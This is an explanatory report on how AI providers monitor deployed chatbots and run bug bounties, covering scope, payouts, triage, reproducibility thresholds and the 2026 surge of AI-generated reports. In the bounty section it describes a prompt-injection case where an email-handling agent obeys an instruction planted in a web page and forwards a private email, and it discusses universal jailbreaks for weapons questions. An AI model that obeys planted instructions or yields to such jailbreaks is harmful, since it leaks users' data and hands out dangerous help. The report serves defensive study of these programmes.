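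The method can still miss a real fault. If the product and the grader change at about the same time, it attributes the change in grades to the grader, because a changed grader's grades are no longer reliable evidence about the product. The company would have to regrade recent answers, preferably using human graders, to find out whether the product had also become worse. The fixed set of answers may also become outdated. For example, a grader could become worse at judging a new programming language without changing its grades for any of the old answers.

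### Grouping conversations without reading them

Grades measure answers against a chosen standard, but a provider also needs to notice problems that nobody thought to grade. Software such as Anthropic's Clio can group similar conversations and describe each group, so staff don't have to read individual users' messages. For example, a sudden increase in conversations where users say that Claude has forgotten their instructions would be a clue to a memory fault.

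The descriptions have to be general enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite research on Clio that describes this as a trade-off between privacy and detail. Suppose a provider hides any group with fewer than 1,000 conversations, and a chatbot starts to give the wrong dose for a rare medicine in 300 of them. The software might put these 300 in a separate group, which would be too small for staff to see. Or it might put them in a group of 200,000 conversations about medicines, where they would make up only 0.15%.

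The software also can't reliably identify users' intentions. A group of conversations about poisons could come from worried parents, crime writers or people planning to hurt someone. If the group grows, staff may need to read some of the conversations to find out why, which the software was meant to avoid.

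## How AI bug bounties work and what they pay for

Monitoring can find a fault only once it has begun to affect people's conversations, so a company has to search for flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Bug bounties pay outsiders to help with that search.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a researcher is testing an AI agent that browses the web and handles its user's email. She asks it to read a web page she wrote, and it follows an instruction in the page and forwards a private email to her. This is a prompt injection, in which a model obeys a command in text it was only supposed to read.

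She first has to check that her finding is within the programme's scope. The safety programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March explicitly covers agents hijacked by other people's text. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google excludes prompt injections but accepts attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information. To qualify there, her report may therefore need to show the stolen email, not only that the agent obeys a web page. Google pays up to $15,000 for a leak of sensitive data from its main AI products and up to $10,000 for one from its minor products.

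If a small company built the agent on another company's model, the researcher may not know which company to report a fault to. Piao and colleagues recommend that makers of AI applications forward such reports to the model's developer or say publicly whose models they use.

Bug bounty programs limit how researchers can test. OpenAI's safety rules require that any account a researcher uses as a victim be their own test account, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Under Anthropic's security policy, updated in May 2026, researchers may exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it exists. They must keep none of the data they come across and put their HackerOne username in every request they send. These limits protect customers but prevent researchers from finding out how many real users are exposed, so the company has to estimate that itself.

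Anthropic pays only for reports with enough detail for its staff to repeat the attack. It also requires a working demonstration, partly to keep out unchecked reports written by AI. OpenAI's safety programme also asks for clear steps to fix the problem. According to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, Google now prefers short reports for its Android and Chrome programmes, with little more than a way to trigger the bug, because its own tools can explain bugs and suggest fixes.

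During triage, reviewers check whether the report is valid, whether someone else sent it first and which team should handle it. OpenAI's safety and security teams can pass reports between their programmes. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each submission within three business days. It pays only for the first report of a flaw, and makes a single payment for several flaws with the same underlying cause. A report can count as a duplicate even if no one else outside the company has reported the flaw. In May 2026, Anthropic was reworking how Claude Code asks for permission to run commands, and warned that it would probably treat reports of flaws covered by that work as duplicates.

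Reviewers then judge severity. For the stolen email, they might consider how sensitive the data is and how easily an attacker could repeat the theft. Jailbreaks are harder to grade. Anthropic has drafted a scale for those that help with cyberattacks, and according to Quartz (2026) it is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four parts:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
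- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

The combined scores give a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is at level 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would be at level 0 today, because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

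Payment usually depends on severity and on the product. At Google, one panel considers each report under both the company's security rules and its abuse rules, and pays the higher reward.

The company also has to repair the flaw. Engineers might make the agent ask its user before forwarding any email, or train the model to ignore instructions in web pages. Training may only make the attack succeed less often, so staff have to decide how low the success rate must be before they call the flaw fixed.

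Anthropic asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation before they publish anything about a flaw, but lets them warn other companies that have similar flaws. OpenAI gives confirmed vulnerabilities a number in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and credits the finder on request. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that its main programme will automatically publish reports that are submitted from December 1, 2026 and earn $10,000 or more, once at least 30 days have passed since the repair. Researchers can stay anonymous. The reports will help others learn what a good finding looks like, but the rule doesn't cover the smaller or rejected findings that would show Google's threshold for a reward.

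### How often an attack has to work

With ordinary software, the same input under the same conditions usually triggers a bug every time. A language model's answers are partly random, so an attack that works once may fail on the next try. OpenAI's safety programme therefore requires a hijacked agent's behaviour to be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts this means, and with few attempts the result depends heavily on luck. If an attack's true success rate is 60% and a reviewer tries it ten times, it has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times and appearing to miss the threshold. An attack with a true rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and appearing to qualify. With 100 attempts, the chance of each error falls below 3%.

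Whether an attack works also depends on the conditions. An agent may obey an instruction planted in a web page when its user asks for a summary of the page, but not when the user asks a specific question about it. The researcher can choose the request that works best, so reviewers have to decide whether real users would make it. If the company updates the model between the report and the review, an attack that worked 80% of the time may stop working. A useful report therefore records the model's version, the settings, the date, the exact steps, and how many attempts succeeded and failed.

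A 50% threshold makes reviewers' work much easier. If an attack works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. If it works 5% of the time, reviewers need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. A low success rate also makes the repair harder to test, because a few failed attempts in a row are weak evidence that the attack can no longer succeed.

But an attack with a low success rate can still be dangerous. If 10,000 people's agents read a planted instruction and 5% follow it, the attacker hijacks 500 of them. The threshold could also exclude a partly repaired flaw. If a repair reduces an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%, a later report of the same attack would not meet it. OpenAI can make exceptions for reports outside its listed categories, but a researcher who finds a rare failure can't count on being paid.

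Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays for universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions instead of one. Accepted researchers test their jailbreaks on a fixed set of harmful questions about biology, and the payment rises with how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. The fixed set makes different attempts comparable, but a researcher who gets a dangerous answer to a question outside it may not be paid.

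### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI runs separate programmes for ordinary security flaws, for misuse of its products and for biological dangers.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Security (April 2023) | Vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products and computer systems | $100,000 before bonuses |
| Safety (March 2026) | Hijacked agents and other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, ways around account restrictions | $7,500 at launch |
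| Biology (private, ongoing since July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's security programme started with rewards from $200 to $20,000, according to the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that the programme had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, when OpenAI raised the maximum to $100,000. A year later the total was 409, according to Infosecurity Magazine, so OpenAI paid for about as many flaws in the third year as in the first two together. The higher maximum may have attracted more researchers, but OpenAI had also released more products to search.

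On November 2, 2026, OpenAI raised the rewards again. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The base reward for a critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT is now up to $30,000, or up to $100,000 if the flaw is exceptional.

Bonuses then multiply the base. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the figures for OpenAI's largest example: 1.3 for a flaw in a recent feature and 1.15 for a high-quality report, plus a loyalty bonus for an established researcher. The example ends at $171,925, so the loyalty bonus must also be 1.15:

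$100,000 × 1.3 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Another of OpenAI's examples is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account after one click. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure matches a $30,000 base plus the same three bonuses, so a newcomer who reported the same flaw in an older feature would get much less. Both examples are hypothetical. Before the increase, researchers who found a vulnerability that exposed private chats received only $5,000, according to Punto Informatico.

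OpenAI's bonus for recent features encourages researchers to test new code, which few people have used yet. Anthropic's security policy treats preview and beta features as "non-core" for their first month, which presumably means lower rewards. That may spare Anthropic from paying for bugs its staff would soon find anyway, but it gives researchers a reason to wait while customers are already using the feature.

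OpenAI's safety programme accepts problems that pose a real risk of harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the programme's top reward as $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with clear steps for fixing them. If an attacker can use someone else's account permissions, the report belongs in the security programme. A researcher's pay for reporting the same harm, such as the loss of private messages, can therefore differ greatly depending on which programme covers it.

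OpenAI's safety programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI decides case by case whether to pay for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a definite remedy.

OpenAI runs a separate bounty programme for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological weapon. In July 2026, it turned a temporary bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing one and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Researchers must apply and agree to keep the details confidential.

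### What other companies pay for

Anthropic makes a similar division between security and the content of its models' answers. Its maximum reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in the programme announced in 2024 to $25,000 in a 2025 programme for a system it had not yet released, and to $35,000 by March 2026. Researchers in the current programme get free access to a version of Anthropic's latest model with the same safeguards as the public one. Anthropic also accepts reports of possible cyberattack jailbreaks in its Claude Fable 5 model through HackerOne.

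In an earlier test in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a demonstration version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions in about a week. Four teams succeeded on all eight questions and shared $55,000. One team used a single universal jailbreak, another used a nearly universal one, and the other two needed several jailbreaks.

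Google started a separate programme for AI flaws in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a main product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* gives a higher figure, apparently because it counts bonuses. By the launch, Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related flaws, according to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025).

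Much of the $430,000 may have come from one invitation-only event. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* states that researchers filed more than 70 reports at an AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 and earned over $400,000. If the $430,000 includes those rewards, Google paid very little for AI flaws outside the event. Either way, AI accounted for a small part of Google's bounty spending, which exceeded $17 million in 2025 alone.

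Microsoft changed its AI bounty rules more often than any other company in Piao and colleagues' study, mostly to adjust how it assesses and prices reports. It publishes a separate table for judging the severity of AI flaws. In 2024, Mozilla started a programme called 0DIN, which pays for flaws in other companies' models. Researchers may therefore be able to sell 0DIN a jailbreak that is out of scope for the model's developer.

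### The rules of 264 companies

The programmes of the largest developers are unusual. Piao and colleagues took their 264 companies from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner and collected every policy they could find on reporting vulnerabilities. About 40% of the companies paid for reports, including ten with private programmes. Another 16% had published rules but offered no money, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. The other 96 had no reporting channel.

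Among developers of generative models, 48% mentioned AI flaws in their policies, compared with 18% of companies in general. Only 8% of these developers had no reporting channel, while 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms had none. Customers use such platforms to build predictive models, so a researcher who finds a flaw in the software behind a credit score may have nowhere to report it.

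Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three groups by how they treat AI flaws:

- 46 were proactive. Nine of these actively encouraged reports on AI, 29 added AI to their ordinary rules with little explanation, and eight directed AI problems to a separate channel that paid nothing.
- 115 had a way to report vulnerabilities but did not mention AI. Some still accept AI flaws in practice. For example, the makers of the coding assistant Cursor repaired a prompt injection although their policy did not mention such attacks.
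- 103 were restrictive. Seven of them explicitly refused reports about AI, and the other 96 were the companies without a channel.

The next table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of flaw. Each percentage includes only the policies that mentioned that kind of flaw, so some are based on very few companies.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
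|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples (small changes to an input that cause errors) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
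| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but its detailed results and these counts give 14%. With only seven policies, one more company could change the figure considerably, but the wider pattern is clearer. Companies nearly always accepted flaws they described in terms of a familiar security consequence, such as access to someone else's data. They were much less willing to accept problems with the content of a model's output.

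Of the 33 bounties that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 offered the same amounts as for other vulnerabilities. Nine offered more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four offered less. None had a higher maximum reward for AI flaws than for its most serious ordinary vulnerabilities.

The earliest mention of AI that Piao and colleagues found dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor declared its AI product out of scope. The project-management software company Asana began to accept reports of prompt injection in 2020. Most other companies changed their rules only after ChatGPT appeared, and 70% of the mentions of AI date from 2023 and 2024. The study ended in August 2025, so it includes neither Google's separate AI programme nor OpenAI's safety programme. Piao and colleagues classed OpenAI among the companies with a separate, unpaid reporting channel.

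### Why companies exclude common faults

OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its first bug bounty, which opened in 2023, because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. A company can repair faulty code that shows one customer another's chats, but no line of code is responsible when a chatbot invents legal cases, so developers may have to retrain the model or change how it looks up information.

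Companies in Piao and colleagues' study gave other reasons for excluding problems. Eight excluded those with too little demonstrable impact, and seven considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Five said nobody could reproduce the problems reliably, and four accepted a low risk in return for a more useful product. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also distinguish a vulnerability, which requires a fix, from a feature that people can misuse. Google would usually keep such a feature and add protections against large-scale misuse.

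Some exclusions reflect a judgement about how much harm the AI adds. Google (2023) excluded reports of harmful uses that other tools already made possible, such as getting an answer that was available online. This prevents a bounty from filling up with answers copied from the web. But a chatbot may make the same information much easier for a beginner to find and understand, so it may add risk even when the information is available elsewhere.

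Cost is a strong argument against paying for every bad answer. At OpenAI's original minimum of $200, 10,000 examples of invented facts would cost $2 million, and the developers might learn almost nothing from the last 9,000. Kotsovinos and Flynn say a product's feedback button is better for reporting such problems because it records the model's version and the user's context, which Google's engineers need to diagnose them.

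The main objection to a narrow scope is that it excludes the faults the public meets most often. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the 320 incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with the policies, and misinformation made up another 15%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. Attacks such as model theft and adversarial examples each accounted for less than 10% of the incidents, though several large companies gave them a lot of attention.

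These shares don't measure how often each fault occurs. Many of the incidents come from news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about a racist chatbot than about a vulnerability that a company has quietly repaired. But the comparison does show that bounties give researchers little reason to work on many of the harms that reach the public. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track these harms through dedicated reporting channels and by monitoring how people use their products, though they do not conclude that companies should pay for every such report.

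OpenAI and Anthropic now offer large rewards for biological jailbreaks, which also lack a discrete fix, so the lack of one cannot fully explain what companies exclude from their bounties. They made these jailbreaks suitable for a bounty by choosing the questions in advance and grading the answers. A company that thought the danger was worth the money could do the same for dangerous medical advice. It could list 50 questions about medicines that people should not take together, and pay researchers who find ordinary ways of asking them that reliably produce a dangerous answer.

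Google's argument about a user's own session has a similar limit. It holds when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but a person who gets instructions for a weapon can harm others, and a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions can harm the user within a single session.

### Bounties for unfair outcomes

A few programmes have paid researchers to look for bias. In 2021, Twitter held what it called the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias, with a top prize of $3,500. It published the code of a model that decided how to crop photographs in previews. Twitter had already begun to phase out the model after users complained that it favoured white faces. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, found that the model tended to favour faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned.

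Proving this kind of fault takes many comparisons. Suppose a researcher suspects that a lender's chatbot discourages people with foreign-sounding names from applying. She sends 200 pairs of enquiries that are identical except for the name. In 160 pairs, both people get the same advice. In 30, the chatbot discourages only the person with the foreign-sounding name, and in 10, only the other person. If names made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about twice in 1,000 such tests. Any one of those 30 results could have been chance, so a reviewer who tried to reproduce only one pair might wrongly reject the report.

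Researchers therefore need enough access to run hundreds of controlled tests. Twitter provided this by releasing its code, but a lender may be unwilling to reveal its model or let strangers send it hundreds of invented applications. Piao and colleagues found that the travel company Skyscanner's policy offers more modest help by giving researchers a sample query for testing its AI for bias. They also found that some companies' updates in 2024 set rewards for particular problems such as bias.

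With bias, the company and the researcher may disagree about which groups to compare or how large a difference is acceptable, whereas an attack on an email agent has a clear victim and an action the agent should never take. Bias can also be hard to fix. Twitter could stop using its cropping model, but a lender that removed names from enquiries might find that postcodes produced much the same disparity.

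### When nobody claims the reward

A bounty that draws no valid reports is weak evidence that a product is safe unless many people searched hard for flaws. Suppose each skilled researcher has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw. If 20 researchers search independently, there is an 82% chance that none of them will find it. If 300 search, the chance falls to about 5%.

Someone who initially gave the flaw a 50% chance of existing should lower that to about 45% after 20 researchers fail to find it, and to about 5% after 300 fail. But researchers often learn the same techniques from each other, so 300 failures may be weaker evidence than 300 independent searches would provide. All 300 could also miss a harder flaw.

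A company that announces "no valid reports" may have received some that reviewers rejected as duplicates, out of scope or too unreliable. Some researchers may also have found a flaw and kept it secret, or sold it to someone who offered more. The result is more informative if the company publishes how many people took part, how long they spent, what access they had and why it rejected their reports. HackerOne's figures for Anthropic's 2025 challenge provide some of this information, whereas OpenAI's total of 409 rewarded vulnerabilities does not show how many people searched or how many reports failed.

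An unclaimed large reward is stronger evidence that a system lacks the flaws in scope than an unclaimed small one, provided that skilled people knew about it and were allowed to try. The evidence applies only to those flaws and the version tested. If 300 experts failed to get a chatbot to answer a set of questions about biological weapons, that would be encouraging about those questions, but it would not show whether the chatbot gives safe advice about medicines.

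## What bounties reward, and what happens when reports outrun reviewers

A bounty can also attract too many reports. Rewards draw skilled researchers but also people who submit guesses, and AI has made a convincing guess very easy to write. In 2026 several companies and open-source projects closed their bounties or restricted who could submit.

### When a report is worth sending

Someone who cares only about money will submit a report if:

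chance of payment × reward > cost of writing the report + any fee

Suppose the reward is $500 and an AI tool can produce a report for $1. The report is worth sending if it has more than a 0.2% chance of payment, because 0.2% of $500 is $1. If every report had exactly that chance, reviewers would receive, on average, 499 worthless reports for each valid one. A researcher who spends ten hours on a report and values her time at $30 an hour needs a 60% chance. A non-refundable fee of $25 would raise the cost of the AI-written report to $26 and the chance it needs to 5.2%.

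The reviewers' time does not appear in the formula, because the sender doesn't pay for it. The database company Turso closed its bounty in May 2026. It estimated that a worthless report took "perhaps a minute" to generate and hours to read and answer, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*

The security company Sophos provides a baseline with its public bug bounty programme, which opened in December 2017. By the time Sophos published *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the programme had received 7,091 submissions and paid $599,695 for 1,343 vulnerabilities. About 19% of submissions earned a reward, averaging $447, so the average submission earned about $85. That is poor pay for a day's work, but if a report costs only $1 to produce, even a 1% chance of $447 justifies submitting it, because that chance is worth $4.47.

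Bounty programs rarely pay their largest advertised rewards. Sophos offered up to $80,000 in 2025, but the highest payment it lists for that year is $8,000. About 420 researchers took part, and Sophos awarded $59,400 in total, an average of about $141 per participant.

### How payment rules shape the search

Most programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw. Suppose a researcher has a 10% chance of finding a $5,000 flaw in 40 hours. Without rivals, she expects to earn $12.50 an hour. If rivals leave her only a one in four chance of being first when she finds it, she expects about $3. She therefore has reason to avoid popular targets, report quickly and keep her work secret. This secrecy means two researchers may spend weeks on the same flaw without knowing it.

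*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes a rule under which the reward starts low and rises until someone reports the flaw. A researcher who has already found it could wait for a higher reward, leaving the flaw unfixed and risking that a rival reports it first.

Secrecy can also hide an attack. In 2022 Sophos paid $20,000 to a researcher who used a pseudonym and claimed to live in Japan, although the device's internet address was in China. Sophos later found that attackers had been using the flaw before the report arrived. The company could not prove a connection but raised the possibility that someone had exploited the flaw and then collected a reward for disclosing it.

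Paying by severity encourages researchers to look for dangerous flaws, but also to exaggerate minor ones. According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who founded the free data-transfer program curl, which many applications use, said that "every report is labeled critical" because reporters hope for a large reward.

Case-by-case awards let a company pay for flaws it did not anticipate in its rules, but they make researchers' income harder to predict. If a researcher thinks reviewers are 40% likely to pay nothing for a $5,000 flaw, the expected value of her reward is $3,000. Blizine (2026) quotes a researcher named Ciolek, who complained that a programme had changed its terms long after he had done the work. He said serious researchers would "price that in as risk" or stop taking part.

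### What Google got for higher rewards

In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important products from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. Most of them worked at Google, and they used its internal records of 957 flaws reported by 487 researchers.

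For each kind of flaw, they calculated an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number found divided by the percentage change in the average payment. An elasticity of 1 means the number of flaws found rose in proportion to pay.

| Kind of flaw | Found per month, before and after | Average payment, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08–0.58) |
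| Exceptional reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36–5.39) |

For flaws in the most important products, the elasticity was 7.24, but the interval was wide, from 2.2 to 32.4. Google received reports of three more of these flaws a month, and this increase is the study's best evidence that higher pay had an effect. The total number of flaws reported rose by about 37%, but tests to isolate the effect of the new rewards were inconclusive.

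If the higher rewards caused the whole increase in exceptional reports, each additional one cost Google about $16,800. That is more than the average payment because Google also paid more for reports it would have received anyway.

The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that two kinds of people take part. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product and need only enough money to make reporting it worthwhile. Professionals respond to higher pay by looking for more valuable flaws or moving from other companies' programmes. Some of Google's gain may therefore have come at other companies' expense, and there were signs that researchers had turned away from medium-value flaws in Google's own programme. The study ended before AI tools for finding flaws became common, so it measures the supply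 of human effort.

### The surge of 2026

HackerOne dates the change to February 2026, when more capable AI models came out. In *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026), the platform's vice president of operations reports that it received 130% more submissions in the third quarter than a year earlier, a record. Other platforms grew too. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) gives figures for HackenProof and Immunefi, which specialise in cryptocurrency software, and Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026) covers Standoff, a Russian platform. The longer comparison for HackerOne comes from Help Net Security's interview with its chief executive, Kara Sprague, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026).

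| Platform | Submissions | Valid or accepted reports |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | 2.8 times the level of January 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Standoff | 18,400 in January–September 2026, up 126% on all of 2025 | 4,700, up 48% on the same months of 2025 |
| HackenProof | 6,100 a month in July–September 2026, 2.4 times the figure for December 2025 | No figure |
| Immunefi | Up 136% on the year in January–September 2026 | No figure |

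The surge therefore brought many more real flaws as well as more invalid reports. Suppose 25 of every 100 reports to HackerOne were valid in January 2025. For every 100 reports then, reviewers would now receive 280, with about 48 valid, and the remainder would have grown from 75 to 232. Sprague notes that a growing part of the remainder is still waiting for a decision or more information. She also can't tell how much of either increase is due to AI, since many good reports now involve it.

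The share of valid reports held steady at first. HackerOne (2026) reported that submissions reached a record in March, 76% above the previous year, while the share confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%.

### Programmes that closed because of worthless reports

The curl project ended its bounty on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg calls the programme a success that had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for just over $100,000. More than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but from the start of 2025 fewer than 5% were. Three or four people read each report, usually spending at least half an hour apiece. That works out to at least ten hours of combined work per real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and at least 30 when 5% are.

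AI was only part of the problem. In mid-2025, Stenberg classed about 20% of submissions as "AI slop", although he suspected that AI had misled some of the other reporters too. He also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Curl's growth in reports was unusual at the time, since HackerOne's figures showed little or no growth for comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails over the same year.

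Google kept most of its programmes open but changed what they paid for. In March 2026 it warned of AI-generated reports that described invented or unimportant flaws (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). In April it shifted its Chrome and Android rewards towards flaws that are still difficult for AI tools to find. In October it temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source programme because invalid automated reports had overwhelmed reviewers, according to Markovic (2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Kommersant reports that Intel ended cash rewards on the platform Intigriti in September.

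Ending payment removes a reason for skilled people to look for faults. In the curl bounty's first five and a half years, one researcher, Harry Sintonen, earned 25 of its 69 rewards. But Stenberg expected the project's best reporters to keep sending reports without pay.

### Figures on flaws in AI systems

Most of these figures concern ordinary software. HackerOne has published some on AI systems, but mainly as growth rates. According to BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'* (2025), HackerOne reported in 2025 a 540% rise in prompt injection vulnerabilities and more than 560 valid reports from autonomous agents, though the agents' reports were not necessarily about AI. Sprague's more recent figures show that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose 222% and that the number of programmes accepting them doubled over two years.

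If both figures cover the same two years, each programme received about 1.6 times as many valid AI reports as before. But these percentages cover only valid reports, so they can't show whether the number of worthless AI reports is growing faster.

AI bounty programs may face the same pressure, because anyone can ask one chatbot to write a plausible account of another's failure, and a reviewer may need dozens of attempts to rule out an attack that works only occasionally. But a company that pays for jailbreaks against a fixed set of forbidden questions can run each submission automatically and grade the results.

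### Valid reports that nobody has time to fix

HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty on March 27, 2026, saying that AI was finding flaws faster than projects could repair them. Better filtering of reports would not solve that problem. The bounty, a shared fund, had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It paid only after a project had confirmed and repaired the flaw, so a worthless report earned nothing.

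The fund gave 80% of each award to the finder and 20% to the project. From a $3,000 award, the volunteers who had to assess the report, write the fix and publish a warning would get $600. As AI makes flaws easier to find, that split looks increasingly out of proportion to the work each side does.

The best public record of a repair backlog comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which is not a bounty. Since April 2026, it has given selected organisations access to the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and reports what it finds to the maintainers, the people who look after each project. It lists these findings in a public ledger. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives a count by the security firm VulnCheck as of November 2:

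| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Not all of the 4,866 are real vulnerabilities. According to the dashboard Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger, the company sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. Stenberg received 45 reports about curl and had assessed 34 by early November. Of those 34, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity, while nine were still undecided. Outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

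The dashboard also gives a higher number of repairs, 629. It may include repairs that the ledger does not yet show, because Anthropic keeps the details of each finding secret until a disclosure period ends. The two sources also show different rates of repair. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained only 15 repairs between September 8 and November 2. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) gives the dashboard's September count as 421, so that count has since risen by 208.

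Even at the faster rate, repairing the other 4,458 reported findings would take more than three years if all needed repair and no new ones arrived. Findings also wait to be reported. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of its reviewed findings to maintainers. Anthropic blames limited capacity for much of the delay.

Organisations with paid engineers can move faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. The ledger therefore indicates the strain on open-source maintainers but doesn't cover everything the project has achieved.

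Companies have backlogs too. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, about 70% of security leaders said confirmed flaws reached them faster than their teams could fix them, and 58% said business priorities delayed fixes for serious flaws. HackerOne, which sells services for managing such backlogs, reports that the survey covered 111 leaders.

A long queue makes it more important to repair the most dangerous flaws first, but automated severity ratings can be misleading. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers classed only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck knew of only two cases of attackers using any of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic. Many flaws in the queue may therefore be safe to leave for a while, but someone has to identify them.

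### Remedies and the people they shut out

Some early remedies failed because they were easy to evade. When curl asked reporters to declare their use of AI, people did so for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day.

Identity checks make bans harder to evade. Between July and September 2026, HackerOne began to require them for anyone submitting to a paid programme, but kept its unpaid programmes open to all. The checks may exclude people without suitable documents, or employees who fear retaliation for reporting a flaw. Lee says the ratio of useful to useless reports is improving, but HackerOne introduced several measures at about the same time, so the effect of identity checks alone is unknown. Submissions still reached a new monthly high in September.

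In October 2026 the developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, began charging one SOL, the network's currency, for each report a researcher wants considered for a bounty. The researcher destroys the token, so there is no refund, even if the report is valid but a duplicate. It is too early to know whether this works. Stenberg rejected fees for curl because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because some people with real findings would not pay. Incidental researchers, who never set out to earn money, seem especially likely to give up.

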